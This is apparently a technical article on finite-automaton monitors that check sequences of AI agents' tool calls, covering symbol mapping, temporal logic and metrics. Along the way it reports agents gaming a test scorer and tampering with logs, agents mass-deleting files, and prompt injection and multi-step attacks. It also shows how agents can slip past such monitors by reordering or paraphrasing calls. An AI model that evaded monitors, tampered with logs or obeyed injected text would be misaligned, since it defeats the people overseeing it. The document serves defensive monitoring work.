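# Finite-automaton monitors with partial-match scores for the tool calls of AI agents

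## Agents, tool calls and what a monitor can see

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. The model requests an action, such as reading a file or sending an email, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. A single action can do harm, but so can a series of actions that each look ordinary, and a check that examines them one at a time misses the series. A finite-automaton monitor is a small program for catching such a series. It reads the agent's actions in order, tracks how far a forbidden sequence has progressed, and raises an alarm when the sequence is complete. Some versions also give a graded score to partly completed sequences.

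The idea comes from runtime verification, which checks a running program against a formal rule. A monitor gives a verdict on one run and proves nothing about the program's other possible runs. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controls for agents, takes this limit from Leucker and Schallhart's 2009 survey.

### The agent loop and its trace

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the loop. The developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a schema that specifies the structure of its arguments. The model replies with a structured request to run one or more tools, but never runs them itself. The application extracts the arguments, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The loop repeats as long as the replies contain tool requests, and ends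 when the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

A tool call is one such request, which names a function and gives its arguments. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request contains an identifier, the name get_weather, and two arguments (the location San Francisco and the unit celsius). The matching result repeats the identifier and contains the text "15 degrees". A call that wires money or empties a folder has the same form.

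An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its tool calls and their results in one run. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor. They also count the messages between user and model as part of the trace. The trace does not include the model's internal reasoning.

How much a trace contains depends on how the logging was set up. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording each tool's name but makes the arguments and results opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. A log made with the default settings can therefore contain little more than a list of tool names. Kekatos and colleagues want twelve fields recorded for every event, including a timestamp, the recipient,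 the source of the data and an identifier for any approval.

### How a run turns harmful

The best-known route is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in data that the agent reads, and the agent follows it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. By October another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026).

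Agents also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

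An agent can pursue a goal its operator did not set. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that, during a security test in July 2026, spent days working on ways to trick the test's scorer and also tried to tamper with logs.

A monitor that has access only to tool calls cannot determine why an agent made them. If an agent sends a restricted record outside the office, the trace can contain the same calls whether a planted email prompted them, the agent misread its task, or the agent had some other aim. An advantage of a rule about the calls is that it can be applied without knowing the agent's motive. But the cause affects how well the rule works, because a mistaken agent does not try to avoid it, while an attacker who knows the rule can look for calls it does not cover.

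### Harm that lies in the sequence

Most guardrails for agents judge the pending call. Kekatos and colleagues list typical rules: refuse a transfer above some amount, restrict the agent to a list of permitted tools, and ask the user before any deletion. Such rules work well against a call that is clearly bad by itself.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, built attacks in which no call is recognizably harmful on its own until the last, and arguably not even that one. In their leading example, a user asks the agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive. The user then asks it to delete the original, since the archive holds a copy, and finally to free disk space by deleting all ZIP files. The last call destroys the only remaining copy. On its own, that call looks routine, and a rule against deleting ZIP files would block many legitimate deletions along with this attack.

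Li and colleagues made 483 chains of this kind and tried them on eight agents, including one built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. On average, the final, harmful step succeeded in 91.2% of cases. The setting favoured the attacker, who typed requests directly as the user, knew the tools and data in advance, and had up to three turns to obtain the last step. The earlier steps were supplied as conversation history, so the agent under test never had to agree to them. The result is good evidence that agents of that generation rarely recognise that the steps add up to harm, but it does not measure how well a monitor would recognise this.

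Reading the calls in order helps a monitor only if legitimate and attacked runs differ in that order. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the payment goes to an account that the lookup returned as a past business partner. In the attacked run, the payment goes to an account that appears only in the text of a planted email. The two runs look identical in a log of tool names. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves that if two histories give a monitor the same input but require different verdicts, no monitor with that input can be right about both. In the banking case, the log lacks provenance, the record of where a value used in a call came from.

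### A five-state automaton

As an example, an office agent handles files and email. A monitor reduces each logged action to one label, called a symbol: r for reading a restricted record, p for packaging it, s for sending it outside, d for deleting the log, and o for anything else. The finite set of symbols is called the alphabet, here Σ = {r, p, s, d, o}. The forbidden sequence is r, p, s, d in that order, with other calls allowed in between.

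A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that moves to exactly one next state for each symbol it reads. It is defined by a set of states, an alphabet, a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. The machine accepts a trace if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. A monitor for forbidden sequences raises the alarm when its DFA accepts.

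The office example needs five states, numbered by how many steps of the sequence have occurred. State 0 is the start and state 4 is the alarm. Each cell below gives the next state.

| State | Matched so far | r | p | s | d | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | r | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | r, p | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | r, p, s | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | r, p, s, d | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

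On the trace r o p s d, the machine moves to state 1 at r and stays there through o. It then moves to state 2 at p, 3 at s and 4 at d, so it raises the alarm at the fifth call. No symbol leads out of state 4, so the alarm stays on for the rest of the run. Advancing at the first opportunity never misses a match, because any p, s and d that follow a later r also follow an earlier one.

A set of traces is called a language, and a language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the traces in it. The language here is Σ\* r Σ\* p Σ\* s Σ\* d Σ\*, where Σ\* stands for any finite string of symbols, including the empty one. Many useful rules are regular, but a rule that each approval permits one sending is not if the agent can save approvals up. The monitor would have to track the number of unused approvals, which has no upper limit, so no finite set of states can represent it.

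*ETAS* (2026), which presents a programming language for agents, builds its monitors in a way that shows why a regular rule needs only finitely many states. Each state stands for the set of continuations that would still keep the rule. After r, the agent may do anything that does not contain p, s, d in order. The same holds after r o r, so both beginnings lead to the same state. After r p s, the agent only has to avoid d. After r p s d, no continuation can satisfy the rule, so the set is empty and the machine stays in that state. The office rule yields five different sets and hence five states, so the running monitor stores only a single number from 0 to 4, however long the trace grows.

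The machine recognizes only the exact sequence it was built for, so it is easy to evade. An agent that pastes the record into the body of an email doesn't need to package it, and the trace r s d leaves the machine in state 1. If the agent packages the record but deletes the log before sending, the trace is r p d s and the machine ends in state 3. In both runs, the agent has sent the record outside and the monitor has raised no alarm.

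### Flagging a run and blocking a call

After the alarm goes off, the system can flag the run for review or block the call before it takes effect. In Ferrando's account, the choice depends first on where the monitor connects to the agent. An observation event reports an action without delaying it, while a decision event comes before the action and holds it until the monitor responds. Blocking requires a decision event, so a monitor that reads finished logs cannot prevent the actions recorded in them.

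The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, allows for both uses. Its specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications log their tool calls for audit. Some calls are outside an application's control, though. Anthropic runs certain tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and those calls usually become visible to the application only after they have finished.

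The office rule raises its alarm at d, after the record has already left at s. A gate with this rule can still save the log, but it acts too late to keep the record inside. A flag raised at d is still fully useful to an investigator. An operator who wants to keep the record inside must forbid the sequence r, p, s or act on a partial match. Either choice will interrupt honest work more often, since people do send packaged records to outside lawyers and auditors.

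When a monitor can block calls, its designer must also decide whether it tracks attempts or only completed effects, a distinction Ferrando makes. If the office monitor counts attempts, a blocked d still moves it to state 4. Under a policy of blocking every call while the monitor is in violation, all later calls then fail, including harmless ones. If the monitor counts only completed effects, it stays in state 3, refuses each further d and allows all other calls. Resetting it to state 0 after each refusal would be a poor fix, because its state would no longer reflect that the agent had read, packaged and sent a record.

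Unlike a silent flag, a block changes what the agent does next. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that sits between an agent and its environment, uses this effect by returning advice when it blocks a call made out of order. The advice names the missing earlier step or corrects the arguments. But Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once blocking alters the calls an agent later proposes, data from runs without the blocking monitor may not reveal how often it will err in use. Replaying old traces therefore gives only a first estimate of how well a blocking monitor will perform, though it is a fair test of a monitor that only flags calls.

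### Recall, benign firing rate and precision

Three ratios describe how well a monitor does. Recall is the share of harmful runs on which it raises an alarm. The benign firing rate is the share of harmless runs on which it raises an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that fall on harmful runs. Suppose an operator puts 1,000 runs of the office agent through a monitor and later learns which were harmful (the counts are invented):

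| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| No alarm | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is 40/50, or 80%. The benign firing rate is 38/950, or 4%. Precision is 40/78, about 51%, so nearly half the alarms are false.

Kekatos and colleagues use the benign firing rate as a stand-in for how much blocking would disrupt benign tasks, since nobody re-ran the tasks to see which would have failed. They judged one set of rules, which fired on 29.3% of benign runs, suitable for sorting runs for human review but not for blocking. Ray uses the equivalent terms "false block" and "miss", but counts them per proposed action. A run of fifty calls has fifty chances of a false block, so a monitor's false-block rate per action can be far lower than its rate per run.

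Precision depends on how common harm is, as well as on the monitor. If a share h of all runs is harmful, then

precision = (h × recall) / (h × recall + (1 − h) × benign firing rate).

In the table, h is 5%. If it fell to one run in a thousand, with recall and benign firing rate unchanged, precision would drop to about 2%. Test collections tend to contain mostly attacked runs. The main set that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, from the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, has 6,680 attacked runs and 123 benign ones. Precision computed on that set would be almost useless for predicting precision in an office where attacks are rare.

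## Turning logged actions into symbols

The office monitor reads single letters such as r and s, but a real log contains tool names, arguments and results. Canonicalisation maps those entries to symbols. The automaton receives only the symbols, so it cannot correct a mistake made at this step.

### From log entry to symbol

In Ferrando's design, the mapping has three stages. An adapter puts every event into a common format, with an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and any data the source supplied. A projection then selects the fields a particular monitor needs, and an abstraction turns those fields into a symbol. Either of these last two stages can discard an event. Two monitors can therefore use the same log with different alphabets.

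*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses a common format with six fields: the time, the actor, the kind of event, the tool, its arguments and a set of labels for the event's meaning. The mapping to this format runs between the agent's planner and the software that executes the tools. Because the agent does not write the record, the record stays accurate even if an attacker has taken over the planner.

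Kekatos and colleagues map each logged call to a symbol that keeps only the call's risk class and the number of its attack chain. One of the STAC chains they map has four calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The search and the read belong to no risk class and produce no symbol, so the monitor receives only an approval followed by a destructive action. Their rule requires only that some approval come before the destructive action, so the missing details don't affect the result. A rule that required approval of that particular deletion would also need the calls' arguments.

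The rule also determines which events the mapping can safely discard. Kekatos and colleagues accept an approval from any earlier point in the run, so the mapping can discard unrelated calls in between. Ferrando tested a rule that accepts an approval only from the last six observations. If the mapping discards some of those observations, the rule may accept an approval that is too old.

### Four labels for one entry

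Suppose the office log contains a call to a tool named share_file. The call shares client_records.zip with a recipient whose address is outside the office, and the result is "shared". Four methods could label this entry as follows.

| Method | Symbol | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | share_file | The name itself |
| Keyword class | export | The name contains "share" |
| Learned event label | event 7 | Words in the entry, grouped by training |
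| Language-model label | "a restricted record left the office" | A model's reading of the entry |

Tool names are the simplest symbols to use for logged actions. The online article *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses the function name when there is one. For agents that act through code, it maps the first word of the command to a category such as edit, search or execute. In its example, a run of 47 messages becomes 11 symbols from an alphabet of 24.

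The article also reports that using coarser labels has little effect on replay, with automata of only two to four symbols still replaying ordinary runs almost perfectly. This is weak support for using coarse labels in a safety monitor, because failed runs replayed as well as successful ones. Labels can describe an agent's normal behavior well and still assign the same symbol to a harmful call and a harmless one.

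The keyword method of Kekatos and colleagues searches the tool's name for word fragments. "Delete" and "purge" indicate a destructive action, "transfer" a financial one, and "upload" and "share" an export. Other keyword lists cover disabling a protection, operating or configuring a device, and giving approval. The method can classify a tool that the method's designer has never seen, provided the tool has a conventional name. But it would label the entry "export" even if the recipient were a colleague, because it ignores the address.

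*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns its labels during training by sorting steps into a fixed number of groups that help it predict whether a run will fail. The groups have no preset meaning, so someone has to inspect the steps behind a label such as "event 7" to find out what it covers. Different actions can share a label, which may be fine for predicting failure but useless for a rule about secrecy.

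*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model to assign labels and formal logic to reason about their order. At each step, the model decides which statements on a list are true. The symbol is the set of true statements, so a list of n statements gives an alphabet of up to 2ⁿ symbols. Small models used this way matched or beat frontier models that judged compliance directly. In the office example, the model could consider both the recipient and the contents of the file.

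Using a model to assign symbols usually requires a model call at every step and introduces some inconsistency. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested models that judge whether an agent's action is safe. Adding only blank space to the end of an action changed 1.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on one benchmark and 2.7% on another. A model that assigns symbols could likewise sometimes give the same action a different symbol.

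### When an exact monitor exists

Throwing information away is harmless if what remains still settles the question. Ferrando makes this precise. Let H be the set of traces that can occur in a deployment. For a trace τ, let b(τ) be the right answer (1 if an alarm is due, 0 if not) and let obs(τ) be the sequence of symbols that the mapping produces. The mapping is sufficient if, for all traces τ and τ′ in H,

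obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

The mapping is sufficient if any two traces in H with the same observation, obs(τ), also have the same correct answer, b(τ). An exact monitor is a function f such that f(obs(τ)) = b(τ) for every τ in H. One exists if and only if the mapping is sufficient.

Suppose first that f exists and that obs(τ) = obs(τ′). Then b(τ) = f(obs(τ)) = f(obs(τ′)) = b(τ′), so the mapping is sufficient.

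Now suppose that the mapping is sufficient. For each symbol sequence w that some trace in H produces, pick one such trace τ and set f(w) = b(τ). The choice of τ does not matter, because all the traces that produce w have the same right answer. So f is correct on every trace in H.

The result guarantees that a function exists, but computing it may take more memory than a finite automaton has. The rule that each approval permits one sending is an example. Whether a mapping is sufficient also depends on H. If an operator gives the agent a new tool, new traces become possible, and a mapping that was sufficient may no longer be.

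Ferrando demonstrated the failure in a running system, where an agent could report on an incident only after someone had approved that incident. The test had six unsafe requests and two safe ones. The system made no errors when the monitor had the incident's identifier. Without the identifier, the system let one unsafe report through, because an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looked the same as an approval and a report for A. In a third configuration, the monitor received no record of the approvals, and the system blocked both safe reports.

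### Merging and splitting

Two actions are interchangeable for a rule if swapping one for the other, anywhere in any trace, never changes the right answer. An ideal mapping gives two actions the same symbol exactly when they are interchangeable. A mapping that labels each action separately can give the same symbol to actions that are not interchangeable, or different symbols to actions that are.

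Merging gives one symbol to two actions, a and a′, that are not interchangeable, so for some beginning u and continuation v, the traces u a v and u a′ v should get different answers. The mapping turns both traces into the same sequence of symbols. If both can occur, the mapping is not sufficient and no monitor that reads its output can be exact. In the office example, this happens if sending a record to a colleague and sending it to an outsider both become s. The monitor then raises the alarm in both cases or in neither, and is wrong in one of them.

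Splitting gives different symbols to interchangeable actions. This loses no information, so it does not rule out an exact monitor. If the office has two packaging tools with the symbols p and q, the automaton's transition table needs a q column identical to its p column. But the designer has to know about q and every other variant to add these columns.

In practice, splitting often causes merging too. A finite alphabet usually has a catch-all symbol, like o in the office, for any action the designer did not list. An unlisted way of packaging a record is therefore mapped to o instead of p, and harmless actions are mapped to o as well. No change to the automaton can recover the difference, so the designer has to change the mapping.

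*CAVA* (Wang, 2026), a design for approving and recording agents' actions, calls the two requirements "semantic equivalence" and "semantic separation". Policies that matched the raw text of a command scored 1.00 for keeping different actions apart but 0 for recognising rewritten forms of the same action. Rules based on a command's first words scored 0.75 on separation and 0 on equivalence. Wang's mapping scored 1.00 on both. The test had 12 rewritten forms and eight checks of separation, all from Wang's own benchmark, so it is weak evidence of how the mapping would perform on unfamiliar commands.

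Adding rules does not necessarily stop different calls from being merged into the same symbol. The first stage of the system in *AgentTrust* (2026) matches patterns in the text of a call. Adding hand-written rules for cloud services changed the results in categories where the wording reveals the danger, but changed them by 0 percentage points in categories where harmful and harmless calls look alike.

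### The test on 54 tool names

Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand, without reference to which attacks the monitor had caught, and checked their keyword classes against these labels. A name could belong to more than one class.

| Class | Correctly assigned | Wrongly assigned | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Disabling a protection | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Financial action | 7 | 0 | 2 |
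| Export | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Device control or configuration | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 3 | 5 |

Precision is the share of keyword-assigned labels that were correct, 27/30 or 0.90. Recall is the share of hand-assigned labels that the keywords found, 27/32 or 0.84. With so few labels, the recall is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 0.93. Misses matter more in some classes than in others. The keywords missed two of the six export tools, so a monitor for leaked records would not detect records sent through either one.

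Earlier versions of the keyword lists matched some tools by mistake. The fragment "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched the word "slack" in two tools for adding and removing users of the messaging service Slack. The recorded runs contained 595 calls to these tools, and each call counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in its run. Similarly, "authorize" matched a tool that only lists authorised personnel, and "transaction" matched tools that only look up past or scheduled payments.

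Kekatos and colleagues replaced "ack" with "acknowledge" and excluded names that begin with read-only verbs such as get_ and list_. These corrections raised detection of successful attacks from 61.6% to 70.1% and precision on the 54 names from 0.84 to 0.90. Since 20 of those names are read-only tools, which the second correction addressed, a fresh set of names would be a fairer test. The corrected list still includes "grant" as a sign of approval, so a tool named grant_access would count as giving permission even if it let a stranger in.

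### Paraphrase and general-purpose tools

An agent paraphrases an action when it achieves the same effect with a different call. If the new call gets a different symbol, the result is a splitting error. This can happen without intent to evade the monitor, since an agent may have two tools that do the same job.

A designer can list the alternatives when the agent has a fixed set of narrow tools, but not when it has a shell, which runs text commands, or a code interpreter, because either one can read, package, send and delete. A monitor that uses only tool names gives all of these actions the same symbol, which is the most extreme form of merging. A monitor that uses the command text can distinguish them, but there are endlessly many ways to write each one.

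Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured how much the written form of an action affects guards that are language models. They took 1,938 actions from two benchmarks and rewrote each one as a Python call and as a shell command. A program converted each version back to check that the tool and arguments were unchanged. The frontier models' error rates changed by at most 3.4 percentage points. But on AgentDojo, the shell form increased the share of harmless actions that four of the five guards built for agents blocked, by 21 to 47 percentage points. One of these, TS-Guard, blocked 29% of harmless actions, up from 7.8%.

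TS-Guard also caught slightly more harmful actions in the shell form, so the rewriting mainly caused false alarms. An automaton that reads tool names would instead miss harmful actions, because every rewritten call would produce the symbol for the shell, and these calls would never complete a forbidden sequence of named tools.

A forty-line parser placed in front of the guards restored the original calls and removed the effect. This worked because the rewriting was designed to be reversible. Demirkiran and Ernstberger note that the parser does not defend against arbitrary code.

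A language model could also decide whether two calls mean the same thing. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) tests GPT-4.1 in this role. The model labeled 97.6% of 1,602 identical pairs equivalent and 2.3% contradictory, and it labeled all 695 pairs with different tools contradictory. Human labels matched the model's on 96.7% of 30 pairs. These results are good evidence that the model detects differences, but little evidence that it recognizes paraphrases. A judge that treated every change of tool as a change of meaning would also have labeled all 695 pairs contradictory, and it would mislabel every paraphrase that used another tool.

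### Why no checker can be perfect

No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they have the same effect, even if only the files changed and the data sent count as effects. If such a checker existed, we could use it to determine whether any program P eventually stops. We would build a program Q that runs P with all its effects suppressed and then writes a file, and use the checker to compare Q with a program that does nothing. If P stops, Q writes the file and the two programs differ. If P runs forever, Q never reaches the file and the two have the same effect. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, in every case, whether a program stops.

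The argument rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but a good one could still exist for the commands that agents usually write, most of which are short. A monitor could also run a command in an isolated copy of the system under a time limit, but the command may behave differently in the real system if the files or network responses differ.

The designer still has to decide what to do with commands that the mapping cannot interpret. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against formal rules, stops such commands. On one benchmark, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effect it could not model, such as general shell commands. This policy is cautious for an agent that rarely needs a shell, but it would make a coding agent almost unusable.

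### Normalising commands and tool calls

Several systems from 2026 do the easier job of converting common variants to a standard form. *CARE* (2026) cleans up a shell command, parses it into a tree, and determines which files its paths refer to and how sensitive those files are. It keeps the original text so that later checks can use both versions. If a case remains unclear, it can send that case to a language model.

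*AgentTrust* (2026), an earlier paper on the system of that name, describes a normaliser that expands disguised commands by rewriting their text, without running them. One command can yield several readings, and the system applies the most severe verdict. An automaton could similarly move to the most advanced state that any reading allows. In the office automaton, this never misses a match that one of the readings would have completed, since a more advanced state has fewer steps left. But it will raise more false alarms.

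Other systems use a common format for actions from different tools. A file read can appear as a shell command, a dedicated tool call or one field of a larger request, and *VIGIL* (2026) converts all three into the same kind of event. *SecureGARD* (2026) records the class of an action, its effects and the role of each argument, so one rule can cover tools with different names.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang et al., 2026) normalises each proposed action by recording the capability used, its target, the expected effect and the resource that led the agent to propose it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the system reduced the attack success rate on one benchmark from 36.3% to 5.5%. It also checks authority and trust, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from normalisation.

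### Labelling effects

A mapping can label the effects of a request, such as which files changed, what data was sent out and where it went, rather than the request itself. Different commands with the same effect then get the same symbol. The monitor can get these labels by predicting the effects, relying on the tools' declarations, or observing what happens.

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts an action's effects before execution. It reduces a shell command, a helper script or a dedicated tool call to the same description of capability, target and scope. It also records the effects it has refused, so that it can detect a second attempt through another tool. Fixed rules handle the clear repeats, and a language model reviews the doubtful ones. As noted above, some programs will have effects that no analysis foresees.

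*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives every tool a declaration of its effect and the resources it reads and writes. A verifier can then check recorded calls without guessing from names or asking a model. The verifier counted 94 cases where an agent deleted or sent something without obtaining confirmation. However, someone has to write a correct declaration for every tool. Declarations also don't help much with a shell, since an accurate one would have to allow for reading or writing almost anything.

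Observing effects requires a recorder below the agent, in the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the system's kernel, to record system operations and capture messages to and from the model in unencrypted form. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to later effects, such as those of a scheduled job that another process may run after the agent has finished. The system labels the file that the agent wrote and passes the label to the process that later uses the file.

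In Bao and colleagues' tests with Claude Code, *AgentSight* slowed three tasks by 1.7% to 4.5%, and the extended system slowed them by 4.5% to 8.0%. These slowdowns are modest, but the accuracy of the labels is less certain because the researchers have not measured how often a label attaches to the wrong event or misses the right one.

Low-level records also have to be mapped to symbols. In the test with the scheduled job, five exchanges with the model produced 165 log entries, and someone would still have to decide which of them amount to "packaged a record" or "sent it outside" before an automaton could use them. Harmless and malicious actions can also still end up with the same symbol. Bao and colleagues point out that whether writing to the file of scheduled jobs is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it, and a record of system operations alone does not contain that request.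 A monitor that blocks calls still has to rely on predicted or declared effects.

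## Building an exact monitor from a rule

The office automaton was small enough to write out by hand. Rules with more conditions are easy to get wrong that way, so people who work on runtime verification usually write the rule as a formula and let a program build the automaton. This monitor is exact for the symbols it reads, meaning it raises the alarm at the first symbol that makes the rule impossible to satisfy, whatever calls follow.

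### Two rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about order in time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs. A formula is true or false at each position of a trace. The formula r is true wherever the trace has the symbol r. The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and the temporal operators refer to later positions.

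| Operator | True at a position if |
|---|---|
| X φ | φ is true at the next position |
| F φ | φ is true there or at some later position |
| G φ | φ is true there and at every later position |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true there or later, and φ is true at every position before that |
| φ W ψ | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true there and at every later position |

A trace satisfies a formula that is true at its first position. The office rule, under which r, p, s and d must never occur in that order, becomes

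φ₁ = ¬F(r ∧ F(p ∧ F(s ∧ F d))).

The expression in the outer brackets describes a read followed at some later point by a packaging, then a sending, then a deletion. F includes the current position, but each position has only one symbol, so satisfying the formula takes four separate calls.

The second rule forbids sending anything outside without an earlier approval. With a new symbol a for an approval, it is

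φ₂ = (¬s) W a.

The rule uses W because a run with no approval and no sending is fine, whereas U would require an approval in every run. One approval covers every later sending. An operator who wants a fresh approval for each sending can write φ₂ ∧ G(s → X φ₂), which restarts the wait for approval after every s.

### Good prefixes, bad prefixes and three verdicts

LTL formulas describe traces that never end, but a monitor has only the part recorded so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, deal with this by considering every way the trace could continue. For a finite trace u and a rule φ, the verdict is

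- violated, if every infinite continuation of u breaks φ (u is then a bad prefix);
- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of u keeps φ (u is then a good prefix);
- undecided, if some continuations keep φ and others break it.

For φ₂, the trace o a is a good prefix, o s is a bad prefix, and o o is undecided. For φ₁, the trace r p s d is a bad prefix, but no trace is a good prefix, because the agent could always complete the forbidden sequence later. A monitor for a forbidden sequence can therefore never clear a run before it ends.

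One way to judge a finished agent run is to treat it as though o followed forever. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) instead uses a version of LTL for finite traces, in which an undecided verdict becomes final when the session closes.

### From formula to automaton

Bauer and colleagues build the three-verdict monitor with a procedure from their earlier work. The procedure uses Büchi automata, which read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton can have several moves for one symbol, and it accepts a trace if some choice of moves passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

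1. Build one Büchi automaton for φ and another for ¬φ.
2. For each state of each automaton, check whether the automaton would accept any trace at all if it started there. It would if the state leads to an accepting state that lies on a cycle. Call such a state live.
3. Reinterpret both machines as automata on finite traces, with the live states as the accepting ones. The first now accepts u exactly when some continuation keeps the rule, and the second accepts u exactly when some continuation breaks it.
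4. Make both machines deterministic. Each new state is the set of old states that the machine could be in after the symbols read so far.
5. Run the two deterministic machines together, with pairs of states as the states of the monitor. If the machine for φ rejects, the verdict is "violated". If the machine for ¬φ rejects, it is "satisfied". If both accept, it is "undecided". They can't both reject, since every continuation either keeps the rule or breaks it.

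For φ₂, the automaton for the rule has two states, both accepting. It stays in the first until an a moves it to the second, where it remains. It has no move for an s that comes before any a. The automaton for ¬φ₂ stays in its first state until an s moves it to an accepting state, and it has no move for an a that comes before any s. All four states are live. Step 4 adds only the empty set, for the missing moves. In step 5, three pairs are reachable.

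| State | On a | On s | On any other symbol | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting | undecided |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved | satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | violated |

For φ₁, the procedure gives the five-state office machine once equivalent states are merged. States 0 to 3 have the verdict "undecided" and state 4 has "violated". A forbidden sequence of m steps needs m + 1 states.

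The monitor can be far larger in the worst case. The Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and step 4 can add another exponential increase because it works with sets of states. Bauer and colleagues give a doubly exponential bound on the monitor's size. If a formula of length 5 led to 2⁵ = 32 states, there could be 2³², or about 4 billion, sets of states.

A monitor can store the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy and rewrite it after each call, which avoids building the whole machine in advance. For example, φ₂ stays the same after o, becomes "true" after a and "false" after an early s. ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, uses this method. Its alarms are always correct but can come late, because a formula may be impossible to satisfy without simplifying to "false".

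### Running many rules at once

An operator with several rules can run a separate monitor for each or combine them into a single product automaton, whose states are combinations of the monitors' states. For ten forbidden sequences of four steps each, the separate monitors have 50 states in total and need ten table lookups per tool call. The product needs one lookup but can have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, states. Ten lookups take negligible time compared with a language model call, so there is little reason to build the product for speed.

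Separate monitors can, however, miss a conflict between rules. Suppose one rule says that the log must eventually be deleted after every read, and another forbids deleting it. After a read, no continuation satisfies both rules, yet each monitor remains undecided. Running step 2 on the combined rules would find the conflict. Forbidden sequences and φ₂ never conflict this way, since an agent that has broken none of them can keep obeying them all by doing only o.

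Xiao and colleagues run their monitors separately, so that each alarm identifies the rule and the call involved. Before deployment, they check whether all the rules can be satisfied at once. If they can't, they list the smallest sets of rules that conflict. This split seems right, because an operator would rather learn of a conflict before the agent starts than halfway through a task.

### A rule no finite trace can decide

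Let n stand for a notice to the owner of a record. The rule that a notice must eventually follow every sending is G(s → F n). After any finite trace, an agent can still satisfy this rule by giving notice and then sending nothing more, or violate it by sending once more and never giving notice. No finite trace is therefore a good or a bad prefix, so the construction yields a one-state monitor whose verdict is always "undecided".

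Bauer and colleagues use a rule of the same form, that every request should eventually be granted, and cite a proposal to call such rules non-monitorable. A rule is usually called monitorable if every finite trace can still grow into a good or a bad prefix. They object to excluding rules that don't meet this definition, because people who monitor real systems often need them. Instead, they split the verdict "undecided" into "possibly true" and "possibly false", depending on whether a request is still open.

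For agents, it is simpler to check the rule at the end of the session, since a notice that has not come by then will not come. A deadline allows an earlier alarm. If the notice must come within k calls of the sending, the rule has bad prefixes, and a monitor can raise an alarm as soon as k calls pass without a notice.

### Windows and counting

A deadline adds states because the monitor has to track how many calls remain to give notice of the oldest sending without one. With a deadline of k calls, the monitor needs k + 2 states: one for when no notice is pending, k for the countdown and one for the violation. Forbidding any sending within k calls after a read also takes k + 2 states, but the countdown restarts at every new read.

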